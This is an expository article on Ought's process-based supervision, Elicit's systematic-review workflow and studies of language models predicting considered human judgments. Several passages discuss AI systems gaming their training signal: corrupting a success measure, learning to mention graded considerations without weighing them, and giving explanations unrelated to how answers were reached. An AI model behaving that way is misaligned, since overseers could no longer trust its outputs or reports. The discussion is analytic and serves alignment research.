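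Ought also worried about judging systems by their results, even when those results are available. Any measure of success captures only whether things seem good, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the job. Evans had described this divergence between easily collected signals and slow approval in 2017. He wanted a better target to optimise, while Ought now wanted to rely less on optimising any final target and more on system components whose jobs people understand.

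Ought ended its argument with the reason for urgency, which is that a developer can take a system made of meaningful steps and adjust every step to raise one overall score. The score goes up, but the steps gradually lose their original meaning, and this is hard to reverse. Ought hoped that a process-based system might resist this by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand, but admitted that this would work only within individual systems. In the discussion of Ought's post, a reader asked why people maintaining a system would impose such a rule while under pressure to improve the score. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, because many robots could share one general-purpose vision network. Another comment gave maintainers a different motive, which is that a system tuned only to a final score may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

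Ought conceded that history counted against process-based systems, since research on computer vision and language had started with structured systems that were later replaced by ones trained end to end. It still argued for learning how to build process-based systems early, so that there would be a practical alternative if systems trained on outcomes caused trouble. Ought thought we would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based when AI transformed the economy.

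### Was the 2018 task outcome supervision?

The 2018 experiments trained algorithms with outcome supervision, as Ought defines it. The researchers scored each algorithm only on how close its predictions came to people's slow judgments, and didn't check how it reached them. A model could have learned that fact-checkers often reject politicians' boasts about spending, and predicted "False" for Romney's claim without considering which budgets to count. The medium judgments don't change this, because they were earlier verdicts rather than steps in an argument.

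The label "outcome supervision" fits the larger plan less well. Ought's essay also describes an AI adviser that helps run a business. Training it on financial returns would be outcome supervision, whereas training it to choose actions "that look good to a human supervisor in foresight" would be process supervision. Evans's agent fits the second description because it picks the action a person would approve of after five days' thought. If it predicted its overseer's judgment correctly, it would have no reason to pursue good results by means the overseer would reject.

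So the plan supervised the agent's actions by process but trained the predictor of approval by outcome. That makes the predictor the weak point once an agent starts searching for high-scoring actions, because nobody could examine how the predictor reached a surprising score. Evans and colleagues had suggested recording people's written reasoning and web searches, which could have made some of this visible.

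People outside Elicit have also taken up the foresight version. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea through Ought to Christiano and notes that it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Filan and a guest discussed this training method on AXRP.

### A literature review, step by step

Ought's example of a good process was a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. Elicit's workflow for systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the research on a question using a stated method, follows nearly the same order of steps. Elicit redesigned this workflow in 2026 around PRISMA 2020, a widely used standard for reporting such reviews.

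| Ought's process for iron supplements | What Elicit does | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question | Drafts criteria for which studies to include | The criteria, which the user can rewrite |
| Search for papers | Runs keyword searches and searches by meaning | The databases and keyword queries |
| Check whether each study is relevant and sound, and drop the rest | Screens abstracts, then full texts | Each decision, with a reason for exclusion and supporting quotations; the user can override it |
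| Note what each remaining study found | Extracts values such as dose or number of participants | The passage, table or figure behind each value |
| Combine the findings | Writes a report on up to 200 papers | The citations and a diagram of how many papers each stage removed |

Suppose the user asks about iron tablets for women with mild anaemia, and Elicit drafts a criterion that admits only studies of severe anaemia. Even if every later step were done correctly, the report would leave out the studies the user needs. A reader who saw only the report might not notice, but someone who checked the criteria would see the mistake before screening began.

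Elicit has some evidence that this kind of check matters. In March 2025 it compared its screening with 58 published reviews and found that the screening had kept 93.6% of the relevant papers. Badly drafted criteria caused about half of the wrongful exclusions, so Elicit estimated that users who corrected the criteria would keep about 96.4%. The figures are the company's own, but they support the practical case for process supervision, since a person could have caught about half the errors by checking the criteria.

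Some of the workflow is harder to inspect. Elicit acknowledges that searching by meaning is less transparent and less reproducible than searching by keyword. The steps run on language models trained by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Users can see these models' answers but not the computation that produced them. Ought accepted in 2022 that every neural network depends on outcome training to some extent, so Elicit supervises the arrangement of the steps much more closely than the steps themselves.

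### How accurate the steps are

Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed independent test in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*. The company gave them free access to Elicit but had no part in designing the test. They took seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences and used Elicit to extract facts that people had already extracted, such as the species studied or whether the authors had declared conflicts of interest.

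The researchers first refined their instructions for Elicit on eight articles per review, allowing up to five attempts for each type of fact. Of 90 sets of instructions, 70 produced at least seven correct answers out of eight, but only 48 of those 70 did so again on eight new articles per review. Overall accuracy on the new articles was about 87%. On a subset of 208 values that two people had extracted independently, the people disagreed with each other on 1.9%, while Elicit's answer differed from the agreed one on 10.6%.

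Much of the difficulty was specifying exactly what Elicit should look for. Lagisz and colleagues found that the original reviews often described their variables vaguely, and Elicit filled the gaps with its own interpretations. For example, it often treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence that the researchers had registered their study plan. The human reviewers knew the difference without having to write it down. Ought's participants had run into the same problem when they tried to break their overall reading of a film review into small steps.

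In other tests, Elicit has come closer to human reviewers. Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, checked 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin disease. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the human reviewers 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Whenever Elicit and the human extracted the same information, that information was correct. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found that 92% of what Elicit extracted from 30 articles was correct, and that it extracted 92% of what it should have.

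The newest figures are higher, but they come from employees of Elicit and the drug company Pfizer. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, November 2026) compared the workflow with Cochrane reviews, which are careful syntheses of medical evidence. The search found 95% of the included studies, abstract screening kept 96.9% of the relevant ones, and full-text screening kept 99.5%. If the losses are independent, about 92 of every 100 relevant studies would remain after all three stages. Full-text screening also let through about 30% of the papers it should have rejected, though a person can remove those more easily than notice a missing study. Extraction was 95.6% accurate on 319 questions about methods, participants and treatments.

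These questions were probably easier than many of those Lagisz and colleagues asked, and Elicit's models have changed since 2025. Nobody can tell from the published results how much each contributed to the gain.

### Why Ought chose a product, and the doubts

*Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) presented Elicit as part of Ought's research rather than a way to pay for it. In its question-and-answer session that August, Ought explained that a method built on reasoning steps that people endorse needs people who care about reasoning well on hard problems, and that researchers do. A product also gave the team quicker feedback than its experiments had. Ought hoped above all to show that a safer design could compete, so that other developers would copy it out of self-interest.

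The plan exposed Ought's method to the commercial pressure that the reader of its 2022 essay had warned about. When Elicit introduced its first research agents in December 2025, it explained that systematic reviews work well for many research questions but not all, since some need sources such as regulatory filings and press releases. The Research Agent can now use search and extraction, which were once separate tools, in any order. Elicit promises sentence-level citations and a visible record of the agent's methods, but a flexible agent gives the user more to check than a fixed sequence of steps does.

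Customers can also give a company commercial reasons to keep its system's steps visible. Researchers who follow PRISMA have to document their searches and exclusions, and drug companies need to defend their decisions to others. These customers would have little use for a system that gave slightly better answers but no record. This is a better answer to the reader's question than Ought had in 2022, but it applies only to the parts of the process that customers ask to see.

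Elicit's new benchmark, BioDecisionBench, grades the reasoning behind advice on drug development as well as the final recommendation. Elicit reports that its agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, against 68.8% for Claude Opus 5. But Elicit describes the agent's models in its update log as trained on the benchmark, so the comparison may overstate the agent's advantage. Once a company trains a system to raise its score for good reasoning, that score becomes an outcome too, and the system can learn to mention the right considerations without giving them any weight.

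A different worry was that Elicit had little to do with preventing dangerous AI. People at the 2022 session asked whether the small models inside the system might be misaligned themselves, and whether a machine good at planning was exactly what they should fear. Ought replied that its case for safety depended on limiting how much any one model could do unobserved, by using smaller models on well-specified tasks and not training them jointly toward one final score. The case did not depend on Elicit only giving advice. Ought did not expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely but thought reducing it would still help. That argument is now harder to apply to Elicit, which relies on some of the most capable general models available.

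Ought also wanted the displayed reasoning to be complete and to be what actually produced the conclusion. It tried to enforce this by limiting the information available to each step. A model given only one paragraph and asked whether it mentions a placebo cannot base its answer on the rest of the paper. It can still misread the paragraph, or produce an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

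Lagisz and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. When they repeated 536 extractions from a second account, 476 values matched exactly, but only 200 supporting quotations and 158 written explanations did. After Elicit upgraded its models, 412 values still matched the originals, but only 51 quotations and no explanations did.

This does not prove that the explanations were false, since a paper may state the same fact in several places and the same reason can be worded in many ways. A direct test would be to delete the quoted passage and see whether the answer changes. If Elicit still reported 40 participants after someone removed every mention of the number, the quotation could not have produced the answer. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A reader can follow a quotation to its source and check the value, and Lagisz and colleagues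 used Elicit's explanations to work out where it had gone wrong.

### What remained of the original agenda

Elicit kept the aim of helping people reach the conclusions they would reach with more time. It does what the original plan called amplification, which means it supports a person's judgment and the person still draws the conclusion. It leaves out the other half of the plan, distillation, and does not try to predict what a particular user would decide after a week's thought.

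The need for slow human labels has shrunk as well. Elicit can check its work against published reviews, because experts have already spent months deciding which studies to include. Evans and colleagues could not use such reviews in 2018, because they needed fast and slow judgments of the same question from the same person.

Calibration has received much less attention. In Ought's placebo example, a model would return a confidence level along with the relevant passage, but the evaluations of Elicit measure how often it is right, not how well it can identify the answers that are likely to be wrong. Hilkenmeier and colleagues' finding suggests that reviewers could partly make up for this by trusting the values on which a person and Elicit agree and spending their remaining time on the others. But someone still has to extract every value by hand first, which is the kind of work the slow-judgment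 project was meant to avoid.

The largest change is that Elicit answers questions of fact, whereas Evans had justified predicting people's judgments, whether right or wrong, by pointing to choices that depend on their preferences. Elicit can report how many trials found that iron reduced fatigue and what side effects they recorded, but it is up to the person taking the tablets to decide whether the benefit is worth the side effects.

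## How well language models predict considered judgments

The algorithms of 2018 made almost no use of the text of the questions, because the language models of the time could not learn enough from such a small dataset. Pretraining has removed that obstacle. A modern language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text before it is given the task. Given Romney's claim and his name, it can identify that the question concerns state budgets and that inflation might matter, even without any earlier answers to that question.

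The Clairvoyant models showed in 2018 that more information about a question does not by itself make a model good at predicting judgments. Most recent studies still score models against the fact-checkers' verdict or the correct number, as the 2017 pilot did, rather than against what a particular person would conclude.

### Political claims

PolitiFact's verdicts are slow judgments too, though they come from an organisation rather than an individual. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how well 15 models could predict these verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked the information. The score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all labels equally. A model scores well on a label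 if it applies that label to most of the claims that deserve it and to few others. Picking among the six labels at random would score about 0.17 at most.

Without search, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Versions trained to reason at length gained only 0.06 on average, and one did worse. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models scored lower with it.

The gain from search is less impressive given that 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which states the verdict. The highest scores, up to 0.90, came when DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles with the verdicts attached, and the right summary was nearly always among them. They concluded that models can match evidence to labels when given the right evidence, but their test doesn't show whether the models did that or just copied the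 label. Copying is fine for finding out whether a claim is true, but it is no use for predicting slow judgments, because the prediction is needed before anyone has spent hours reaching a verdict.

Removing search doesn't fully solve this problem, because the verdict may have been in a model's pretraining data. Jacobson's article on Romney, for example, has been online since 2012. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured both kinds of leak. Letting models use evidence published after a claim raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on AVeriTeC, a standard collection of real claims. It made almost no difference on a second collection, where searches turned up little later evidence. The paper also found substantial traces of memorised outcomes inside the models that may not show up in overall accuracy figures.

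Reporters at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put a neutrally worded question about a claim to several chatbots just before publishing their own article on it. This prevents the most obvious leak, in which a chatbot repeats the published verdict. The reporters found multiple errors, including chatbots that mistook AI-generated political banners for real ones. These examples don't provide an error rate, but a test of prediction needs the same timing.

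Finding recent facts is no longer the main difficulty. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC stories from the same day, and the best answered more than 90% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice. The answers to those questions were in news reports, but a fact-checker often has to decide what a claim means and which evidence counts.

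Newer models still tend to rate true claims as misleading too often. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family to score how misleading posts were, and checked its scores against 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts. The average score rose steadily from true claims to false ones, but even claims that PolitiFact rated fully true averaged 0.66. The model correctly classified 92% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52% of the true and mostly true ones. Because about 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 89%, slightly lower than calling every claim false would achieve. This might be acceptable for flagging falsehoods, but the model is poor at predicting a fact-checker's verdict on claims the checker would rate true.

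Judging how much of the remaining error is due to the models requires knowing how well any predictor could do. The 2018 report had no estimate of this, but more recent work offers a rough one. *@Grok Is This True?* compares ratings by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer questions on the social network X, with those of human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts from 2025. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. A second fact-checker's rating is therefore not much better than a chatbot's for predicting what one fact-checker will say. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, rather than through X, did about as well as a second fact-checker.

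Noise in the labels also limits what benchmarks can show. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) examines failures on several collections of claims, attributes most of these failures to problems with the human labels, and warns that gaps of less than five points between systems may not be meaningful. Systems did worst on the label "conflicting evidence", scoring between 0 and about 0.2 out of 1.

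The same weakness appears in the strongest models of mid-2026. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by Lenz Research, which runs a fact-checking platform, gave five of them about 1,000 claims that users had submitted since May. The models could search the web, and each chose one of five verdicts for each claim. All five agreed on 37% of the 997 claims that they all rated. They agreed on 54% of the claims that at least three rated "True", but on only 5% of those that at least three rated "Mostly True". Middle verdicts like "Mostly True" are the ones that depend on judgment, such as deciding whether Romney's "cut" should allow for inflation.

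The study doesn't include correct answers, but its figures still put an upper limit on accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research gave the same verdict on 49% of claims. If each claim has one right verdict, at least one of them was wrong on the other 51%, so their average accuracy was at most about 75%. Yet the five models in the study gave 76% of their answers a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. Part of the disagreement is over where "True" ends and "Mostly True" begins, which may have no right answer, but a model that accounted for this ambiguity would have reported less confidence.

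### Fermi estimates

In 2018 participants only had to say whether a quantity was above or below a given number, whereas recent benchmarks require an estimate of the quantity itself. Someone whose estimate is 50 times too high can still answer the above-or-below question correctly, so scores on the recent benchmarks look much worse and cannot be compared with the old ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 models that anyone can download on 529 Fermi questions. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12–34% of questions and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30–63%. The models were small or medium-sized and had their extended reasoning modes switched off, so these were quick answers that took little compute, and they are weak evidence of how well the best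 current systems perform.

The study tested whether many quick answers can take the place of a slow one. Each model answered every question about 350 times, and the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 30. If a model's errors on a question were random, too high as often as too low, averaging 30 answers would have cut the error by 74–79%, but for the typical model it cut the error by only 1.7%. Nearly all the error was common to every answer the model gave to the same question. For example, if a model overestimates a coin's weight tenfold every time it is asked, the average of 30 answers is also ten times too high.

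Letting the models discuss their answers didn't help either. Over three rounds, the answers within a team moved 93% closer together, while the error they shared stayed the same. Agreement after discussion therefore didn't indicate who was right here, though it could look like a considered judgment. Combining different models helped a little, but never beat the most accurate model alone. People in the 2017 pilot gained far more from extra time, because they used it to do a calculation they hadn't done yet.

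All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover near two million. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that people's judgments of size also drift toward the middle of the range. If models and people made similar errors on the same questions, a model's errors could provide the help in predicting human errors that the Clairvoyant models lacked. The study compared models only with the correct answers and with each other, so it doesn't show whether models and people err alike on individual questions.

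Calibration, which mattered more to Ought than accuracy, has been a weak point. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for ranges that they were 99% sure contained the answer to a Fermi question. On average, the ranges contained it about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly changed the result:

| Confidence requested from GPT-4o mini | Ranges that held the answer | The same, using the model's internal probabilities |
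|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers ignored the model's stated confidence and used the probabilities it assigned to each possible power of ten. They took the smallest set of answers whose probabilities added up to the requested level. The resulting ranges were much better, though still too narrow, which shows that the probabilities contained information about the model's uncertainty that its stated confidence left out.

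Epstein and colleagues also corrected the stated ranges afterwards. On a set of practice questions with known answers, they measured how far the true answer fell outside each range. They then widened every new range by the amount that would have made 99% of the practice ranges contain the true answer. This worked on the test questions and comes with a mathematical guarantee, provided that the new questions are of the same kind as the practice ones. Ought wanted calibration for cases where a system has to notice that it has met something unfamiliar, and a correction learned from familiar questions isn't guaranteed to work there.

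The larger models of late 2025 had a similar problem. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six of them to estimate real-world statistics and express their uncertainty as a probability distribution. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on five real cases, and a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

### From conclusions to arguments

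Factual questions were a stand-in for the questions Evans cared about, which have no answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, a group now at Redwood Research, built a dataset for questions of that kind, called LMCA, which they describe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025). They start from the observation that philosophers rarely settle whether a theory is true but often agree on whether an argument for or against it is good. The dataset consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

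One text is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". All three experts gave this critique overall ratings at or near 0, because the premise only reports what someone believes. According to another critique, the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which commits us to whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks people should do. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model in mid-2025, gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its insight.

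An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. That counts as a slow judgment under the definition used in 2018, though it is much less than five hours. The experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on several points, such as how central its target is and how far the critique succeeds, then give an overall rating. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly everything, so a model that predicts the ratings is mostly predicting one person's judgments.

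The main score is based on pairs of critiques of the same text. If a model puts the two in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between the expert's ratings. If it ties them, the penalty is half that. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a penalty of 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia gives a penalty of roughly 1. The error is the average penalty.

GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Several small models were no better than chance. Cooper and colleagues found that written reasoning made little difference, helping some models slightly and hurting others. They suspect that companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it does not carry over to predicting judgments.

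Measured by mean squared error, the models' results look much more like those of 2018. Only a few of the best models had a lower error than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3. Squared error is higher when a model rates everything too generously, even if it ranks the critiques correctly, which is partly why Cooper and colleagues chose the pairwise score. The pairwise score suits a test of whether models can recognise a good argument. But a system that acts on predicted approval also needs to predict the rating itself, because its decision may depend on whether a person would find a plan good enough.

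Models have improved since. By August 2026 the dataset had grown from 951 critiques to 1,461, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) had combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the part of the index based on LMCA as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Like the pairwise score, a correlation doesn't measure whether a model rates all critiques too generously.

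Because the experts disagree with one another, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. The best models of August 2026 were still well below that, but scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching 85 around the summer of 2027.

### Training a model on an expert's ratings

All of these models rated critiques after reading instructions, without training on the experts' ratings. In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained a model to reproduce those ratings. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to what Evans and Stuhlmüller set out to do, because a fast model learns to give in one step the verdict that an expert reached by thinking.

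The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized Chinese model whose weights are public. They asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next character, so if it gives 70% to "8" and 30% to "7", its rating is the probability-weighted average, 7.7. This takes one pass through the network and produces the same rating every time. If the model reasoned in writing first, its ratings would vary between attempts and several would have to be averaged.

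Qwen predicted almost as well without written reasoning as with it. Before any training, its pairwise error was 0.1082 in one pass and 0.0997 with reasoning. Reasoning made a larger difference for Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, whose error was 0.0651 without it and 0.0501 with it. The Claude figures are only roughly comparable because Anthropic does not release the model's probabilities, so the researchers had to average eight short answers instead.

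One-pass ratings also avoid a shortage of data. Training a model to reason like the expert would require examples of the expert's reasoning, and LMCA contains few, but the model's one-digit rating can be compared directly with the expert's number.

The researchers trained the model to match a bell-shaped target centred on the expert's rating. If the expert's rating corresponds to 7, the target puts most of the probability on 7, less on 6 and 8, and very little on 1. This penalises near misses only lightly, which suits the expert's imprecise ratings. If training had penalised only the gap between the model's average and the expert's rating, the model could have put half its probability on 0 and half on 9 for a critique of middling quality, and the average would still have been right.

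The model therefore learns to produce a whole distribution, which the 2018 scoring rule did not reward algorithms for doing. The experiment measured only how well the model ranked critiques, not its calibration. Researchers could easily check whether the model's errors are larger where its distribution is wider.

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways and went through each training set three times. The trained model ranked unseen critiques better than the original in all five cases. On average this closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8. Three passes turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers trained for longer and also tested a Mandarin translation:

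| Training on split 4 | Error, English | Error, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 passes, 343 critiques | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 passes, 262 critiques | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Twelve passes over the training data cut the English error by 52%, even though the researchers had set aside a quarter of the training texts to monitor progress. By then the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly. In 2018 that would have suggested that it had memorised quirks and would fail on new questions, but here the error on new critiques kept falling. An expert would need about 44 hours to produce 262 ratings at 10 minutes each. The 2018 algorithms learned far less from thousands of slow judgments by volunteers.

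The training used no fast judgments, although the original plan had depended on them. Pretraining now supplies the knowledge that the 2018 algorithms lacked, and a few hundred slow labels seem to be enough to train the model to use it. The researchers think that the model could already judge arguments fairly well and that training elicited this ability.

What exactly did it learn? Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. On one test set, the expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or below:

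| Bad critiques | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more by the original model | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original Qwen gave high ratings too easily, especially to fluent machine-written prose. Part of the difference may arise because the dataset's creators deliberately included some critiques that earlier model judges had overrated. Rejecting these also reduces the error a lot, because putting a critique rated 0.05 above one rated 0.9 counts as an error of 0.85, while confusing one rated 0.7 with one rated 0.8 counts as only 0.1. The error could therefore halve without the model getting much better at telling a good argument from a very good one, a skill that would matter more than rejecting bad critiques for an adviser on difficult questions.

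To check whether the model had merely learned to penalize a certain style, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage. It did worse than the original model on two of the five Mandarin test sets, which the researchers think may be partly because they stopped training early. They acknowledge that a model could still rely on surface cues that survive rewording. Length is a plausible one. Cooper and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong, and a paraphrase of a long critique is usually long too.

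The twelve-pass result comes from a single split, so its exact size is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned one expert's taste or the quality of arguments in general. Other experts had rated some of the same critiques, so the researchers could have tested whether the model predicted Cooper's ratings better than theirs. If it did, it would have learned how a particular person judges, which no 2018 algorithm could do.

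### Predicting judgments after discussion

A rating made in 10 minutes may change after more thought. The LMCA team tested this on 52 critiques in 2025, with nearly the structure that Evans and Stuhlmüller wanted. Four to six experts first rated each critique without seeing the others' ratings. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a rating only if an argument persuaded them.

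The table shows how far various ratings were from the average rating the experts gave after discussion. Half of this distance is the gap in the overall rating, and the rest is a weighted mix of the gaps on more specific points.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts' final ratings | 0.058–0.069 |
| Cooper's, after checking them again alone | 0.077 |
| Experts' first ratings | 0.081–0.127 |
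| GPT-5's ratings | 0.169 |

Every expert's first rating predicted the experts' average rating after discussion better than GPT-5 did. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each expert's final rating is part of that average and people tend to stick with their first answer. It also covers few critiques, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and later models are better judges. Still, it shows why a model that predicts considered judgments should be tested against the demanding baseline of repeating the person's first answer.

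GPT-5 did not have the experts' first ratings. A system built on the original plan would use them to predict the revised ones. Some of the revisions look predictable. Many of the large disagreements arose because two experts had read a text differently, or because someone had misjudged what share of a critique's claims was correct, and a model could learn to spot where either is likely. When Cooper went back over her ratings on her own, their distance from the eventual consensus fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could compare her ratings with the best models', but felt that this had helped far less than looking again.

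Three large disagreements remained after discussion. One concerned a critique of the claim that only interference by other people can make a person less free, so poverty does not. According to the critique, neither someone born without legs nor someone whose government removed their legs at birth is free to walk. The experts' overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the example. On questions like this, there is no single considered judgment to predict, so the prediction task has to specify whose judgment is meant.

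Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine predicts individual people's judgments. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Georgina Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it helps small groups find common ground. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might endorse. A second, a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system turns the predictions into rankings, holds a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Participants criticise this statement, and the process repeats with revised drafts.

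The predictions seem to be informative. People endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most. This is evidence that a model can learn something about a person's preferences from a paragraph in their own words, whereas the 2018 algorithms had only a handful of probabilities to work from.

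But a whole round of deliberation takes about 15 minutes, and the reward model learned from rankings people made during that time. Participants also changed their views during the process, which left the groups less divided. The machine predicts which statement a person will accept, not what that person will think about the voting age after the discussion.

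## How slow labels are obtained now

Training the conceptual-reasoning judge required only a few hundred expert ratings, each of which took about ten minutes. Many questions worth deliberating about take far longer, and Ought allowed up to five hours for a slow judgment. Anyone collecting labels for such questions has to decide how to divide limited human time or find a substitute for it.

### What 100 hours buys

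| Division of 100 hours | Slow labels (5 hours each) | Fast labels (30 seconds each) |
|---|---|---|
| All on slow judgments | 20 | 0 |
| Half on each | 10 | 6,000 |
| All on fast judgments | 0 | 12,000 |

The best row depends partly on what is wrong with the fast labels. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average probability that Alice would give to thousands of political claims if she researched each one for five hours. If her slow answers have a standard deviation of 30 points across claims, an average of 20 of them will typically be off by about 7 points. An average of 12,000 fast answers has almost no random error. But if Alice's fast answers are 12 points too high on average because she trusts claims too readily, collecting more of them won't reduce that error.

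With the mixed budget, Alice gives both a fast and a slow answer to ten claims, and only fast answers to the other 6,000. The researcher averages the fast answers, then corrects the result by the average gap between fast and slow answers on the ten claims. If that gap varies by 10 points from claim to claim, the corrected estimate will be off by about 3 points, the best result of the three budgets. If the gap varies by 30 points, the error rises to more than 9 points, and 20 slow labels would have been better. The mixed budget and the 20 slow labels are equally accurate when the gap varies by about 21 points.

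Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

(λ/U) × Σ g(W) + (1/L) × Σ [Z − λ × g(W)]

The first sum runs over U questions that have only a prediction, g(W). The second runs over L questions that also have a slow label, Z. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. It is 1 in Alice's example, and a λ of 0 leaves them out. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as using the slow labels alone. The method corrects only an average, so it doesn't show which of Alice's 6,000 fast answers she would change.

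The predictions can also come from a language model, but they help only if they match human judgments reasonably well. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human preferences with 1,000 or 2,000 from a model. The model's preferences correlated only weakly with the human ones, so a standard version of the correction barely improved the estimate. The gain was much larger when the researchers first identified the comparisons on which the model's preferences tended to match people's.

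Predicting individual judgments requires training a model on the labels. Ought suggested treating fast judgments as error-prone labels, and also using them as a regularizer to keep the model from fitting the quirks of a few slow examples too closely. The number of labels needed, fast or slow, depends on how much the model has already learned. A model that can already tell a strong argument from a weak one needs only enough examples to learn that this is what the researcher wants.

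### Good labels against many labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on tasks such as science questions and reading comprehension, all converted to yes-or-no questions. They used an imaginary currency in which a good (correct) label always cost $1, and set the price of a weak label, produced by a small language model, at 10 cents. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

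For budgets up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best. Between $256 and $512, a mixture of weak and good labels did best, and from $1,024, good labels alone did. In a related comparison on three of the tasks, the best mixture at $257 contained about nine weak labels for every good one, so roughly half the money went on each. That mixture gave 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best use of $65.

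Ought's 100 hours are enough for 20 slow labels, which is equivalent to a $20 budget here. Taken literally, the result implies that all 100 hours should go to fast judgments. But slow labels can be the better choice for a model with more knowledge. On a set of exam questions, even 1,024 good labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 were enough to elicit most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, the smallest number that OpenAI's training service accepted, so 20 slow labels could be plenty for a model like that.

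Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that their tasks are well represented in the text that models learn from. A considered judgment about a new policy proposal is probably not in that text, so ten examples may be far too few to teach a model to predict it. Mallen and Belrose's good labels were also correct answers rather than people's conclusions.

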